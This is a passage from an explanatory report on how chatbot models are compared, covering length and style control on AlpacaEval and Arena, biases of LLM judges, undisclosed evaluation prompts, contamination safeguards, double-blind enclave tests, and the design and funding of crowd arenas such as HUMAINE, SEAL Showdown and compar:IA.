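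*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar weakness. Changing the length instructions given to a fine-tuned Llama 3 moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper instead proposes stating the desired length in each prompt, so that a model that exceeds it has failed to follow the instruction.

A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, and the regression attributed the losses to their length. The edited answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

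### Style control on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a related correction for Arena's human votes. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: response length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_{s=1}^{4}\lambda_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\right)$$

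Here $f_{s,A}$ is the amount of feature $s$ in A's answer, such as its number of headers, and $\lambda_s$ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20, but one of 520 counts as about the same length as one of 500. Normalising puts the four features on a common scale, so their effects can be compared.

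The adjusted scores are the strengths $\xi$, without the style terms. The difference $\xi_A - \xi_B$ predicts how often A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS estimated an effect of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z_s$ is one standard deviation, a model whose answer is one unit longer but otherwise equal would win 56% of the time, a lead of about 43 Elo points. A 60% win rate obtained with that extra length would fall to 54% after adjustment.

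Arena estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate one for each candidate. A single developer therefore has less influence over Arena's estimate, which depends on everyone's votes. However, Arena's method assumes that extra length helps every model equally on every kind of prompt.

The estimated effects also depend on which features the analyst includes. Without length in the model, the effect of lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. These choices changed the rankings considerably:

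| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Using Arena's data and published corrections, Anthropic could have advertised eighth place for Claude 3 Opus by controlling only for Markdown, and Google could have done the same for its Gemini model by controlling only for length.

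### What happens when only the presentation changes

Researchers can test whether formatting caused a verdict by rewriting an answer and asking the judge again. Regressions on existing answers can't show causation directly.

*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, first looked for features that might explain why LLM judges disagreed with people. It then took cases where the judge and the human raters agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and recorded how often the judge's choice changed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the average reversal rates were:

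| Feature | Reversals |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices in a test of sensitivity to lists, more than the average judge. In a separate test, it reversed 36.6% when an answer's length changed.

These rates overstate the effect of layout if the rewrites also changed the content. Turning a paragraph into a "comprehensive" list may well add points that the paragraph lacked. *VoirDire* (2026) warns of this problem in an older set of rewrites, in which GPT-4 added emojis, headings and bold text to answers but could also rephrase or expand them. Some choices might also have reversed if the same comparison had been rerun without changes, as happened in Yorke's experiment.

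Soumik also found a large formatting effect. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges, mostly in favour of Markdown over plain prose, while position bias never exceeded 0.04 on the same scale. Randomising or swapping the answer order may therefore address only the smaller of the two biases.

Some corrections act on the judge instead of the score. Soumik tried nine, and one of them raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* describes a separate model that checks a judge's decision for signs of bias and prompts the judge to reconsider. An eight-billion-parameter version raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5% on average and their consistency by 10.9%. *Auditing the Judge* leaves the judge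 unchanged and subtracts the estimated effect of each feature. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

### When length carries content

The main objection to length control is that it can remove real differences in quality along with bias. If model A works through a mathematics problem step by step and model B gives only the answer, users may prefer A's longer response because they can follow and check the reasoning. A regression that includes length but has no measure of clear reasoning will attribute part of A's advantage to length and lower its adjusted score. LMSYS gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could increase both length and quality, and acknowledges that its analysis can't account for it.

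The problem is hard to avoid because the regression learns the effect of length partly from how the length gap between the same two models' answers varies across prompts, and that gap often exists because one answer contains more substance. Soumik's experiment confirms that judges can have good reason to choose the longer answer, since they chose it 88% to 100% of the time when it was complete and the shorter one was cut off.

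Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. If the correction had mostly removed real differences in quality, the correlation should have fallen. This is only moderately strong evidence for the correction, since the improvement had a p-value of 0.07. It also concerns how much the LLM judge overvalued length compared with Arena's voters. It can't show whether the voters themselves overvalued length, which is the question for style control on Arena.

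Randomised experiments would give better evidence, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. A test of formatting would show half of the voters an answer with headings and bold text, and the other half the same words as plain paragraphs. Length is harder to test because the words added to lengthen an answer may be useful. The best available test may be to ask both models for answers of the same length, which measures how well each uses a fixed amount of space.

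### Features left out of the formula

A correction covers only the features the analyst thought to measure. Arena's first version of style control left out emojis and tone, and Arena found in 2025 that both affected votes. Arena used a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

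Meta probably gained from features of the Llama model's answers that the correction had missed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model's drop suggests that an enthusiastic tone accounted for some of its popularity. But tone, like length, can be part of a good answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this was because some users had asked the models to insult them.

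Adding more features is unlikely to close the gap completely. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds of bias and found that even strong judges remained susceptible to several. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search for biases automatically and can find ones missing from existing lists. Each added feature also gives the analyst another choice, such as which model to use to classify tone.

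### Whether to adjust

An evaluator can also defend skipping the adjustment. In 2026 Arena wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of a chat model's job. It was more concerned that an attractive answer could hide errors, so it began measuring errors directly. In a sample of battles, Arena extracts the claims that a web search can check, estimates the probability that each is true, and compares the two answers' average probabilities. An optional leaderboard weights this comparison at 25% and human preference at 75%.

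This approach lets a model keep the benefit of a long, well-formatted answer if its claims are true. It covers only checkable facts, so it does nothing about padding in an essay or an unhelpful list in a letter. Because it averages over claims, a developer might also raise a model's score by having it add obvious truths. The choice of weight also affects the result. As Arena increased the weight, the scores of OpenAI's models rose or stayed level, while those of Anthropic's models fell or stayed level.

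The unadjusted win rate is better for predicting which model a company's customers will like, because customers will see the answers with their actual length and formatting. The adjusted rate is more useful if the company plans to set the length and format itself.

Controlling for length can change which of two models appears better. On AlpacaEval in March 2024, the open model Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM won 33.2% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus won 29.0%. The open model's answers were on average more than 80% longer than Claude's. With length control, its win rate fell to 29.7%, while Claude's rose to 40.4%. Either developer could have reported a lead of several points from the same answers and verdicts.

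The choice matters enough that the rules of one prediction market specified the ranking "with style control on". The market, listed by Struct with about $1 million in trading, was on which company would have the top-ranked model on Arena at the end of June 2026. A developer can be equally specific by reporting the raw and adjusted win rates, the average length of each model's answers and the features used in the adjustment. If the two rates favour different models, readers will then know that the result depends on how much length and formatting should count.

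## What can outsiders learn from comparisons on prompts that are never released?

The win rates in launch announcements often come from evaluation prompts that the developer has not released. Outsiders then cannot rerun the comparison, try another judge on the same answers, or check whether the mix of requests favored the new model. Developers have good reasons to withhold their prompts, but they could still tell readers much more about the comparison.

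### What recent announcements disclose

*Claude Sonnet 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool preferred the new model to its predecessor roughly 70% of the time, and to Opus 4.5, the company's top model in November 2025, 59% of the time. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer, to the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time. In *Mistral Small 3* (2025), Mistral AI reports using an outside company to compare its model with several others. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* lists human evaluations of a larger Mistral model released in May 2025.

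| Model | Prompts | Raters | Opponent | Tie rule | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Work in Claude Code, number not stated | Users in early testing | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5 pro | Over 1,000 real-world reasoning prompts | Outside experts | GPT-5 thinking | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral Small 3 | Over 1,000 proprietary coding and general prompts | Unnamed outside company | Several models, in a chart | Not explained in the text | Not stated in the text |
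| Mistral Medium 3 | Not stated | Unnamed third party | Five models from other companies | Not stated | Not stated |

Readers can still judge whether luck explains Anthropic's win rates. If the verdicts were independent, about 20 would be enough to distinguish a 70% win rate from an even match, and about 115 would be enough for 59%. A company with many users could easily collect that many, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But 115 verdicts from ten people are weaker evidence than 115 from different people, and Anthropic did not state how many users took part, how it recruited them or whether they knew which model they were using. People who know they are trying a newer model may expect it to be better.

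Mistral AI acknowledged that human verdicts sometimes differ starkly from public benchmarks, but said it was confident in its own results because it had taken extra care to be fair. Readers most need to see the prompts when verdicts and benchmarks disagree, so they can judge whether the benchmarks missed something users value or the hidden prompts suited Mistral's model.

### Percentages that point to a small sample

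NVIDIA's page gives the win rates for Mistral Medium 3 to two decimal places. The model won 81.82% of its comparisons with Llama 4 Maverick, 69.23% with Command-A and 37.50% with DeepSeek 3.1, which match 9 out of 11, 9 out of 13 and 3 out of 8. All eleven distinct win rates on the page match fractions with a denominator of 17 or less. Only about 1% of two-decimal percentages do, so comparisons on hundreds of prompts would be very unlikely to produce eleven such rates.

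The figures probably come from very small samples, although 90 wins out of 110 would also give 81.82%. Each pair of win rates adds up to 100%, so the evaluators may have dropped ties and used more prompts than the fractions suggest. If the result against Llama 4 Maverick rests on 11 decisive verdicts, its 95% interval runs from 48% to 98%, which includes an even match. The evaluators could have resolved this uncertainty by reporting the number of verdicts, without revealing any prompts.

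Mistral published losses as well as wins. Its model scored 40% against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 37.5% against DeepSeek 3.1, but the samples are so small that these losses are as uncertain as the wins.

Meta disclosed more about some of its earlier models. Its 2023 paper on Llama 2 described a comparison on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, and reported wins and ties separately. The largest chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so readers could calculate a win rate of about 52% by counting each tie as half a win. Meta also warned that the set contained no coding or reasoning prompts. For Llama 3 in 2024, it used 1,800 prompts covering 12 kinds of use, and barred its modelling teams from seeing them so that they wouldn't accidentally tune the model to the test (overfitting). Meta kept both sets private.

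### What readers can't check

Even if a developer describes an unreleased set in detail, readers have to trust the description. They can't see which prompts the filters removed, or whether the new model did badly on them. Without the answers, they can't judge whether a longer response won because it was padded or because it was more useful. They also can't test whether another judge would pick the same winner, or find out whether the developer trained the model on the same prompts. Nor can they catch honest mistakes, such as a batch of garbled prompts.

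Readers also can't tell whether a reported win rate comes from one planned comparison or is the best of several. Suppose a developer reports a 54% win rate for a new model on 500 hidden prompts. If the new model and its opponent are equally good, a single comparison will give a result at least that high 3.7% of the time, and the best of ten independent comparisons will do so 31% of the time. If the new model's true win rate is 54%, those chances rise to 50% and almost 100%.

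If the developer ran one comparison, a result of 54% or more is therefore about 14 times as likely for the better model as for an equal one, but only about 3 times as likely if the developer picked the best of ten.

If the developer published the prompts, outsiders could run them with other judges, instructions and scoring rules, and see whether the new model still won. They would not learn from the prompts how many comparisons the developer had tried.

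### Why developers keep prompts secret

The main argument for keeping prompts secret is that published prompts end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it tested. It also cites research in which leaked test data inflated scores, especially in larger models. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

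Those examples involve questions with correct answers, which a model can memorise. Most prompts in a preference comparison have no single correct answer, but a developer can still train a model to write the kind of answer judges prefer for those prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, from ICLR Blogposts, points out that developers of models such as Google's Gemma fine-tuned them on Arena conversations, and describes this as a way to raise their Arena scores.

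A prompt can leak even if nobody publishes it. When an evaluator tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the full prompt and may log it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where candidates have limited memories and rarely pass on many of the questions.

Keeping prompts secret can also encourage developers to improve their models more broadly. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which people who don't know how much each performance measure will count have to spread their effort across all of them. If a third of the prompts are creative writing, a developer who doesn't know this has less reason to concentrate on creative writing and more reason to improve everything.

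Privacy is another reason to withhold prompts. For its *GPT-5.5* system card, OpenAI used past user conversations, with identifying details removed, to test how often the model produced disallowed content. Such conversations would also provide realistic prompts for a preference comparison. But a request can describe an unusual illness or include an employer's code, so it may be unsafe to publish even without the user's name.

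Developers can sometimes test models on new material instead of secret material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, which OpenAI created because it was concerned that earlier exposure to known vulnerabilities had affected one of its models' scores. Newly written prompts would protect a preference comparison in a similar way, but only until they entered the training data of later models.

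### Who should be kept from seeing the test?

According to a session description from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contamination is impossible when a model has never seen the benchmark and so can't train against it. This requires keeping the prompts from the model's developer as well as the public. In most in-house comparisons, the developer collects the prompts, stores them and runs the test, so it can tune its own model to the test even though rivals can't.

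A team that checks each new training run against the same 500 prompts and keeps the version that scores best gradually fits its model to those prompts, perhaps without meaning to and even if it never trains on them. Meta's rule that its modelling teams can't access the prompts reduces this risk, but outsiders can't verify that everyone followed it.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private while publishing its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They count the method for combining results as content, because developers can optimise for a known scoring rule. That concern is reasonable when someone else runs the test, but a developer that runs its own comparison already knows the rule, so hiding it from readers does not prevent gaming.

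Privacy justifies withholding the prompts and answers, no matter who has the prompts, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of prompts in each category, the judge's instructions or the number of ties.

### Releasing a sample, or releasing the prompts later

A developer can publish some of its prompts and keep the rest private. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks based on work from 44 occupations. Experts choose the output they prefer and explain why. According to the paper, OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks with their reference files and offers a public automated grader. Outsiders can judge whether those tasks are realistic and try other models on them, but they can't see the other 1,100.

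Outsiders can also use a sample to roughly check the overall result. If a developer releases a random 220 of 1,320 tasks and the model wins about half of all the tasks, its win rate on the sample should be within 6 points of its overall win rate 95% of the time. A much lower rate on the sample would suggest that the hidden tasks were more favourable than the developer had implied. If a later model's rate is much higher on the sample than overall, that could mean it was trained on the public tasks.

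This check fails if the developer hand-picks the sample. To prevent that, an outsider could choose the tasks at random after the developer has announced the result.

A developer can also publish the whole set of prompts after a delay, perhaps when it replaces the model. Outsiders can then check whether an old claim was fair, and a developer who expects that check has a reason to be careful. But the companies may have withdrawn both models by then, so a useful release would include the original answers and verdicts as well as the prompts. The developer also needs a new hidden set, and win rates on the new set are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Replacing a quarter of the prompts each year would keep some continuity. A delay does not help when the prompts come from private user conversations, because those remain private.

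### Fingerprinting the prompts

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma produces a different one. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents.

Suppose a developer publishes a hash of its 500 prompts before a comparison and gives the prompts to an auditor a year later. If the auditor computes the same hash, the developer has not added, removed or edited any prompts since publishing it. If the developer had dropped a dozen mathematics prompts after seeing the verdicts, the hashes would differ. The same method works for the judge's instructions and the scoring code.

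The developer can also hash each prompt separately, with random text added so that nobody can confirm a guess at a short prompt. An auditor can then choose prompts at random and ask to see only those. If 5% of the prompts don't fit the developer's description of the set, 60 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A hash doesn't show that the prompts were fair or that the developer kept them out of training. A developer could also hash twenty prompt sets, run a comparison on each and reveal only the set with the best result. To rule this out, the developer would have to list every hash in one public place and account for each.

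### Giving the prompts to someone else

An outside organisation can hold the prompts and run the comparison itself. The *AITE FAQ* describes a programme in which NIST, the US government's standards agency, tests volunteered models on data their developers have not seen. NIST has tested face recognition systems in a similar way for years. Truong and colleagues say those tests are credible partly because NIST has no commercial stake in the results, and partly because it publishes detailed reports that include analyses of errors.

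Commercial evaluators can have conflicts of interest. Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards on unpublished prompts, but it also sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that an evaluator in this position has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients.

The same post describes an experiment on what could go wrong even if such an evaluator acted in good faith. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the annotators at two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and a separate model was trained on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' answers to 805 other prompts. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 49% of the time, while Claude preferred it 61% of the time.

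A buyer of training data could therefore gain about 12 points by having the seller evaluate its model, without seeing any test prompts. The effect could be smaller with human annotators, whose tastes may be less uniform than a language model's. An evaluator can reduce the effect by using different people to produce training data and to judge models, and it can disclose its business relationships so that readers can take them into account.

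An outside evaluator doesn't always need the developer's cooperation. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) describes how the research company Prolific tested three new OpenAI models with members of the public and published their rankings the day after launch. But testing models through their developers' servers exposes the prompts to those developers, so Scale AI excludes models that may have been exposed to its prompts in an earlier test.

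### Tests the developer never sees

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which outsiders tested one of its models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the method "double-blind" because Google can't see the prompts and the evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The term doesn't refer to whether raters know which model wrote an answer.

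The method uses a secure enclave, in which the computer's chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. The chips also sign a hash of the software inside with a secret key built in at the factory. The evaluator and the developer both check the hash to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The evaluator then uploads the prompts and the developer uploads the model. The test runs only after both have approved the code, and the results go to whichever side they have chosen.

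According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. OpenMined, the non-profit which develops PySyft, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, but only with a public model and public data.

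The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, so the evaluators could not fully check whether it could copy the prompts out of the enclave. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. The computing overhead was under 5%, and the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. The company Tinfoil (2026) describes a similar "clean room" for outside auditors, who leave with only the results.

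Google's trial tested safety, with AVERI's staff assessing the MLCommons responses. A pairwise comparison would also need answers from a second model. This is easy if the second model is open, because the evaluator can run it privately, or if it is an older model from the same developer, because it can go into the enclave too. If it is another company's closed model, that company would also have to put it in an enclave. Otherwise the evaluator would have to send the prompts to the company's servers, where the company could see them. Using a hosted LLM judge would likewise expose the prompts to the judge's host.

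Even with a perfect enclave, the developer could choose which version of its model to submit. If only the developer received the results, it could also run several tests and announce only the wins. The developer would therefore need to agree, before the first test, that the evaluator can publish every result.

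## Which choices does a crowd arena take away from developers?

A developer that enters a model on Arena gives up most of the choices it would make in its own comparison. Visitors write the prompts and vote, while Arena picks the opponents and computes the score.

| Choice | In a developer's own comparison | On Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The developer collects and filters them | Visitors type whatever they want |
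| Opponent | The developer names it | The site draws one for each battle |
| Model names | The developer decides whether judges see them | Visitors see them only after voting |
| Judge | The developer hires people or picks an LLM | Anyone who visits can vote |
| Number of verdicts | The developer can stop at any point | Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes |
| Scoring | The developer picks a rule | One published method covers every model |
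| Publication | The developer can keep a loss private | Arena publishes the score of every public model it tests |

The prompts also keep changing. In 2025 LMArena said that around 70% of each month's prompts were new, and concluded that no model could be prepared for its test in advance. Developers can't know how next month's prompts will be worded, but they can predict that many will be about code.

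Hiding the models' names keeps a company's reputation from influencing votes. Visitors can also chat with models they have picked by name, but votes from those chats don't count towards the ranking.

Because the site draws the pairs, a developer can't choose an old or weak opponent. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, though Arena shows new and leading models more often. Unequal draws could distort the scores. For example, a model that wins 60% of 300 battles against one opponent and 50% of 100 battles against another of the same strength has a plain average of 57.5%, but it would be 55% if the two opponents counted equally. So Arena reweights the battles when it computes the scores.

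### The rules of April 2026

Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena lists a model on its leaderboard once the model's rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. With 1,000 decisive votes against opponents of known strength, an average model's rating has a 95% margin of error of about 22 Elo points. That is precise enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank models of similar strength.

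Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't pause the test or end it early, and it publishes the final score. A developer therefore can't stop the test while its model is ahead. If two models are equally good, a developer who checks the result once, at the end, will see a statistically significant win 2.5% of the time. One who checks ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant win, will see one about 10% of the time.

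Arena also tests unreleased models under anonymous labels. If the developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Fresh votes help because the early score may be the highest of several, and therefore too high. The policy leaves open whether Arena discards the earlier votes or adds the fresh ones to them. If Arena pooled 1,000 early votes with 3,000 fresh ones, a quarter of the overstatement would remain.

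A developer can also get a score listed up to two weeks before a model's general release. The developer must first promise publicly to release the model within that time, and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, so the rule depends heavily on the developer's honesty.

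Arena can retire a model from battles, for example because a newer version exists or several companies offer cheaper models with better scores. It keeps a public list of all retired models.

The rules require every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to include only public models. Up to 80% of battles can therefore include a model that is available only to its developer outside the arena.

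### What stays with the developer

A developer may still choose the system prompt for the model it enters. In tests on Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues found that one line asking for more detail can raise a score, at least when an LLM is the judge. Customers who use the model with a different system prompt may get answers unlike those that won the votes.

The developer also decides which ranking to advertise. Arena publishes separate rankings for text, web development, documents, search and several kinds of image and video work, so a developer can lead its announcement with whichever one makes its model look best.

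Developers have much more freedom before release. They can test several private variants and withdraw any of them, a practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. Arena also shares the conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

### Who votes, and what they ask

Arena's rules constrain developers but don't determine who visits the site. People who choose to spend time comparing chatbots are probably more interested in AI than most. LMArena argues that unpaid votes are high-quality because they come from genuine interest, and that its users include experts whom labelling firms can't hire. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) objects that popular leaderboards rely on hobbyists. Gu works for Scale AI, which launched a rival arena with that post.

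Like the mix of prompts, the mix of voters can change the ranking. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific to compare 28 models for the company's HUMAINE leaderboard. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

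Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth, respectively. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of the average shift in rank is probably noise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial disagreement between groups in Arena's own data.

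Different groups of voters ask different kinds of questions. Jung and colleagues classed about 30% of Arena's prompts as programming and software development. On Scale's arena, coding makes up 12.4%, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). In HUMAINE, users sought information in 71.5% of conversations and technical help in only 2.4%. The three studies used different categories, but the gaps are too large for that to explain them fully.

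Experts also ask different questions. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, found that health professionals asked 11% of all health questions but about 24% of those on surgery and on severe psychiatric disorders. If few clinicians visit an arena, its voters will test models on those subjects less often and be less able to judge the answers.

A model built for hard problems gains little if visitors seldom ask about them. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were far more common. In the overall ranking, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 26 Elo points lower with thinking than without it. Part of that gap comes from Scale's adjustment for loading time, which lowers the scores of slower models.

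### Can voters recognise a correct answer?

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to tell whether a confident reply is right. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers.

HUMAINE offers some evidence on what voters do when they can't tell which answer is better. Participants compared two models on four qualities and then overall. Those aged 18–34 called a tie on task performance and reasoning in 32% of comparisons, but called an overall tie in only 9.7%. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they named an overall winner without finding either model better at the task.

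Participants may have decided those votes on tone or presentation. That is reasonable if the answers were equally good, but not if the participant missed a mistake in one of them. Participants of all ages called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that these qualities seldom come up clearly enough in ordinary conversations for people to compare them.

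Popularity and test results can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a collection of standardised tests. HELM doesn't measure how pleasant a conversation is, so both ranks may be accurate.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) adjusted 127,092 votes from France's public arena for formatting, length and language. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. When they compared the original and adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no sign that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

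### Other ways to choose the voters and the prompts

Several other arenas also keep prompts and verdicts out of developers' hands, but they recruit different voters and draw pairs differently.

| Arena | Who votes | Who supplies the prompts | Who picks the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Any visitor, unpaid | The voter | The site |
| HUMAINE | Paid participants from 22 demographic groups | The voter | An algorithm that favours close contests |
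| SEAL Showdown | Verified Scale contributors, unpaid for voting | The voter, during an ordinary chat | The voter's current model meets an opponent drawn by the site |
| compar:IA | Any visitor, unpaid, mostly French-speaking | The voter | Usually the site, sometimes the voter |
| Decentralized Arena | Language models | Software | The ranking algorithm |

HUMAINE gives up open access so it can control who votes. It pays participants £9 an hour and requires at least three messages before they can judge, so they have more than a single answer to compare. Both models receive the same messages, and Prolific runs them with default settings, so developers can't choose a system prompt.

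Petrova and colleagues then weight the results to match the census. Each model has an overall strength $\theta$, plus an adjustment $u_{a,g}$ for each group $g$ on each demographic axis $a$ (age, ethnicity and politics). The published strength is

$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{a}\sum_{g} w_{a,g}\,u_{a,g}$$

where $w_{a,g}$ is the group's share of the population. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three axes together on the same scale as one. If older people make up too small a share of the participants, this formula gives their preferences the weight they would have in a representative sample.

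The weighting can't correct for traits it leaves out, such as education or experience with chatbots, and HUMAINE covers only two countries. Census weights are also a choice. They suit a question about the whole population, but a company whose customers are mostly students would want different weights. Prolific's *HUMAINE* page still presented the leaderboard as live in August 2026.

SEAL Showdown collects votes from people already using Scale's chat application. Occasionally, the application shows them a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer, though they can skip the comparison. Scale verifies its users and allows each person only one account. About 60% of users have taken part in at most three battles, and people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of all battles, so a small group of enthusiasts can't dominate the result.

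Voters differ greatly from the general public, although Gu calls the rankings representative. The voters' median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or over, and 88.6% have a degree. Given how much age mattered in HUMAINE, this could affect the order of the models.

Scale mostly runs models with their default settings, but this doesn't treat every model equally. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers by default and tended to rank lower, which Scale attributes partly to voters' preference for well-formatted text. A developer allowed to set the system prompt could have fixed the formatting with a one-line instruction.

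Scale is stricter than Arena about data. It promises to wait at least 60 days before selling or sharing data that resembles the votes behind the ranking. It also gives 30 days' notice before removing a model. In May 2026, Scale Labs was still publishing a Showdown ranking, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first.

France's compar:IA is a public service run by the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital agency. It requires no account, so it is easy to use, but researchers cannot tell how many votes came from the same person. Schools use it heavily, and *compar:IA* projected that more than 1.5 million students would use the service in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. Science, technology and education already account for about 32% of its prompts.

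Visitors to compar:IA can also pick the two models themselves, in which case they know which models are competing but not which one wrote which answer. Zilinskas and colleagues found that 19% of decisive French-language votes came from such pairs. The site has published a ranking since November 2025 and updates it weekly. Its July 2026 data release covered at least 119 models.

*Decentralized Arena*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, replaces human voters with language models that judge one another's answers. Software selects the questions, and a new model can enter the ranking without facing every other model. This is much cheaper than collecting human votes. However, the ranked companies built the judging models, so any self-preference or other bias in those models can affect the ranking. No single developer chooses the judge, but the ranking can't provide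 an independent human view.

### Who pays for Arena?

Some of Arena's customers make the models it ranks. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and incorporated in 2025. That September it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback.

In June 2026 Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the company had annualised revenue of $100 million, or about $8.3 million a month. The figure was $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). Customers pay by usage, not by fixed subscription, so revenue could fall quickly if they ran fewer tests. The Next Web also reports that Yupp, the only other start-up with a crowdsourced model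 ranking, shut down in March.

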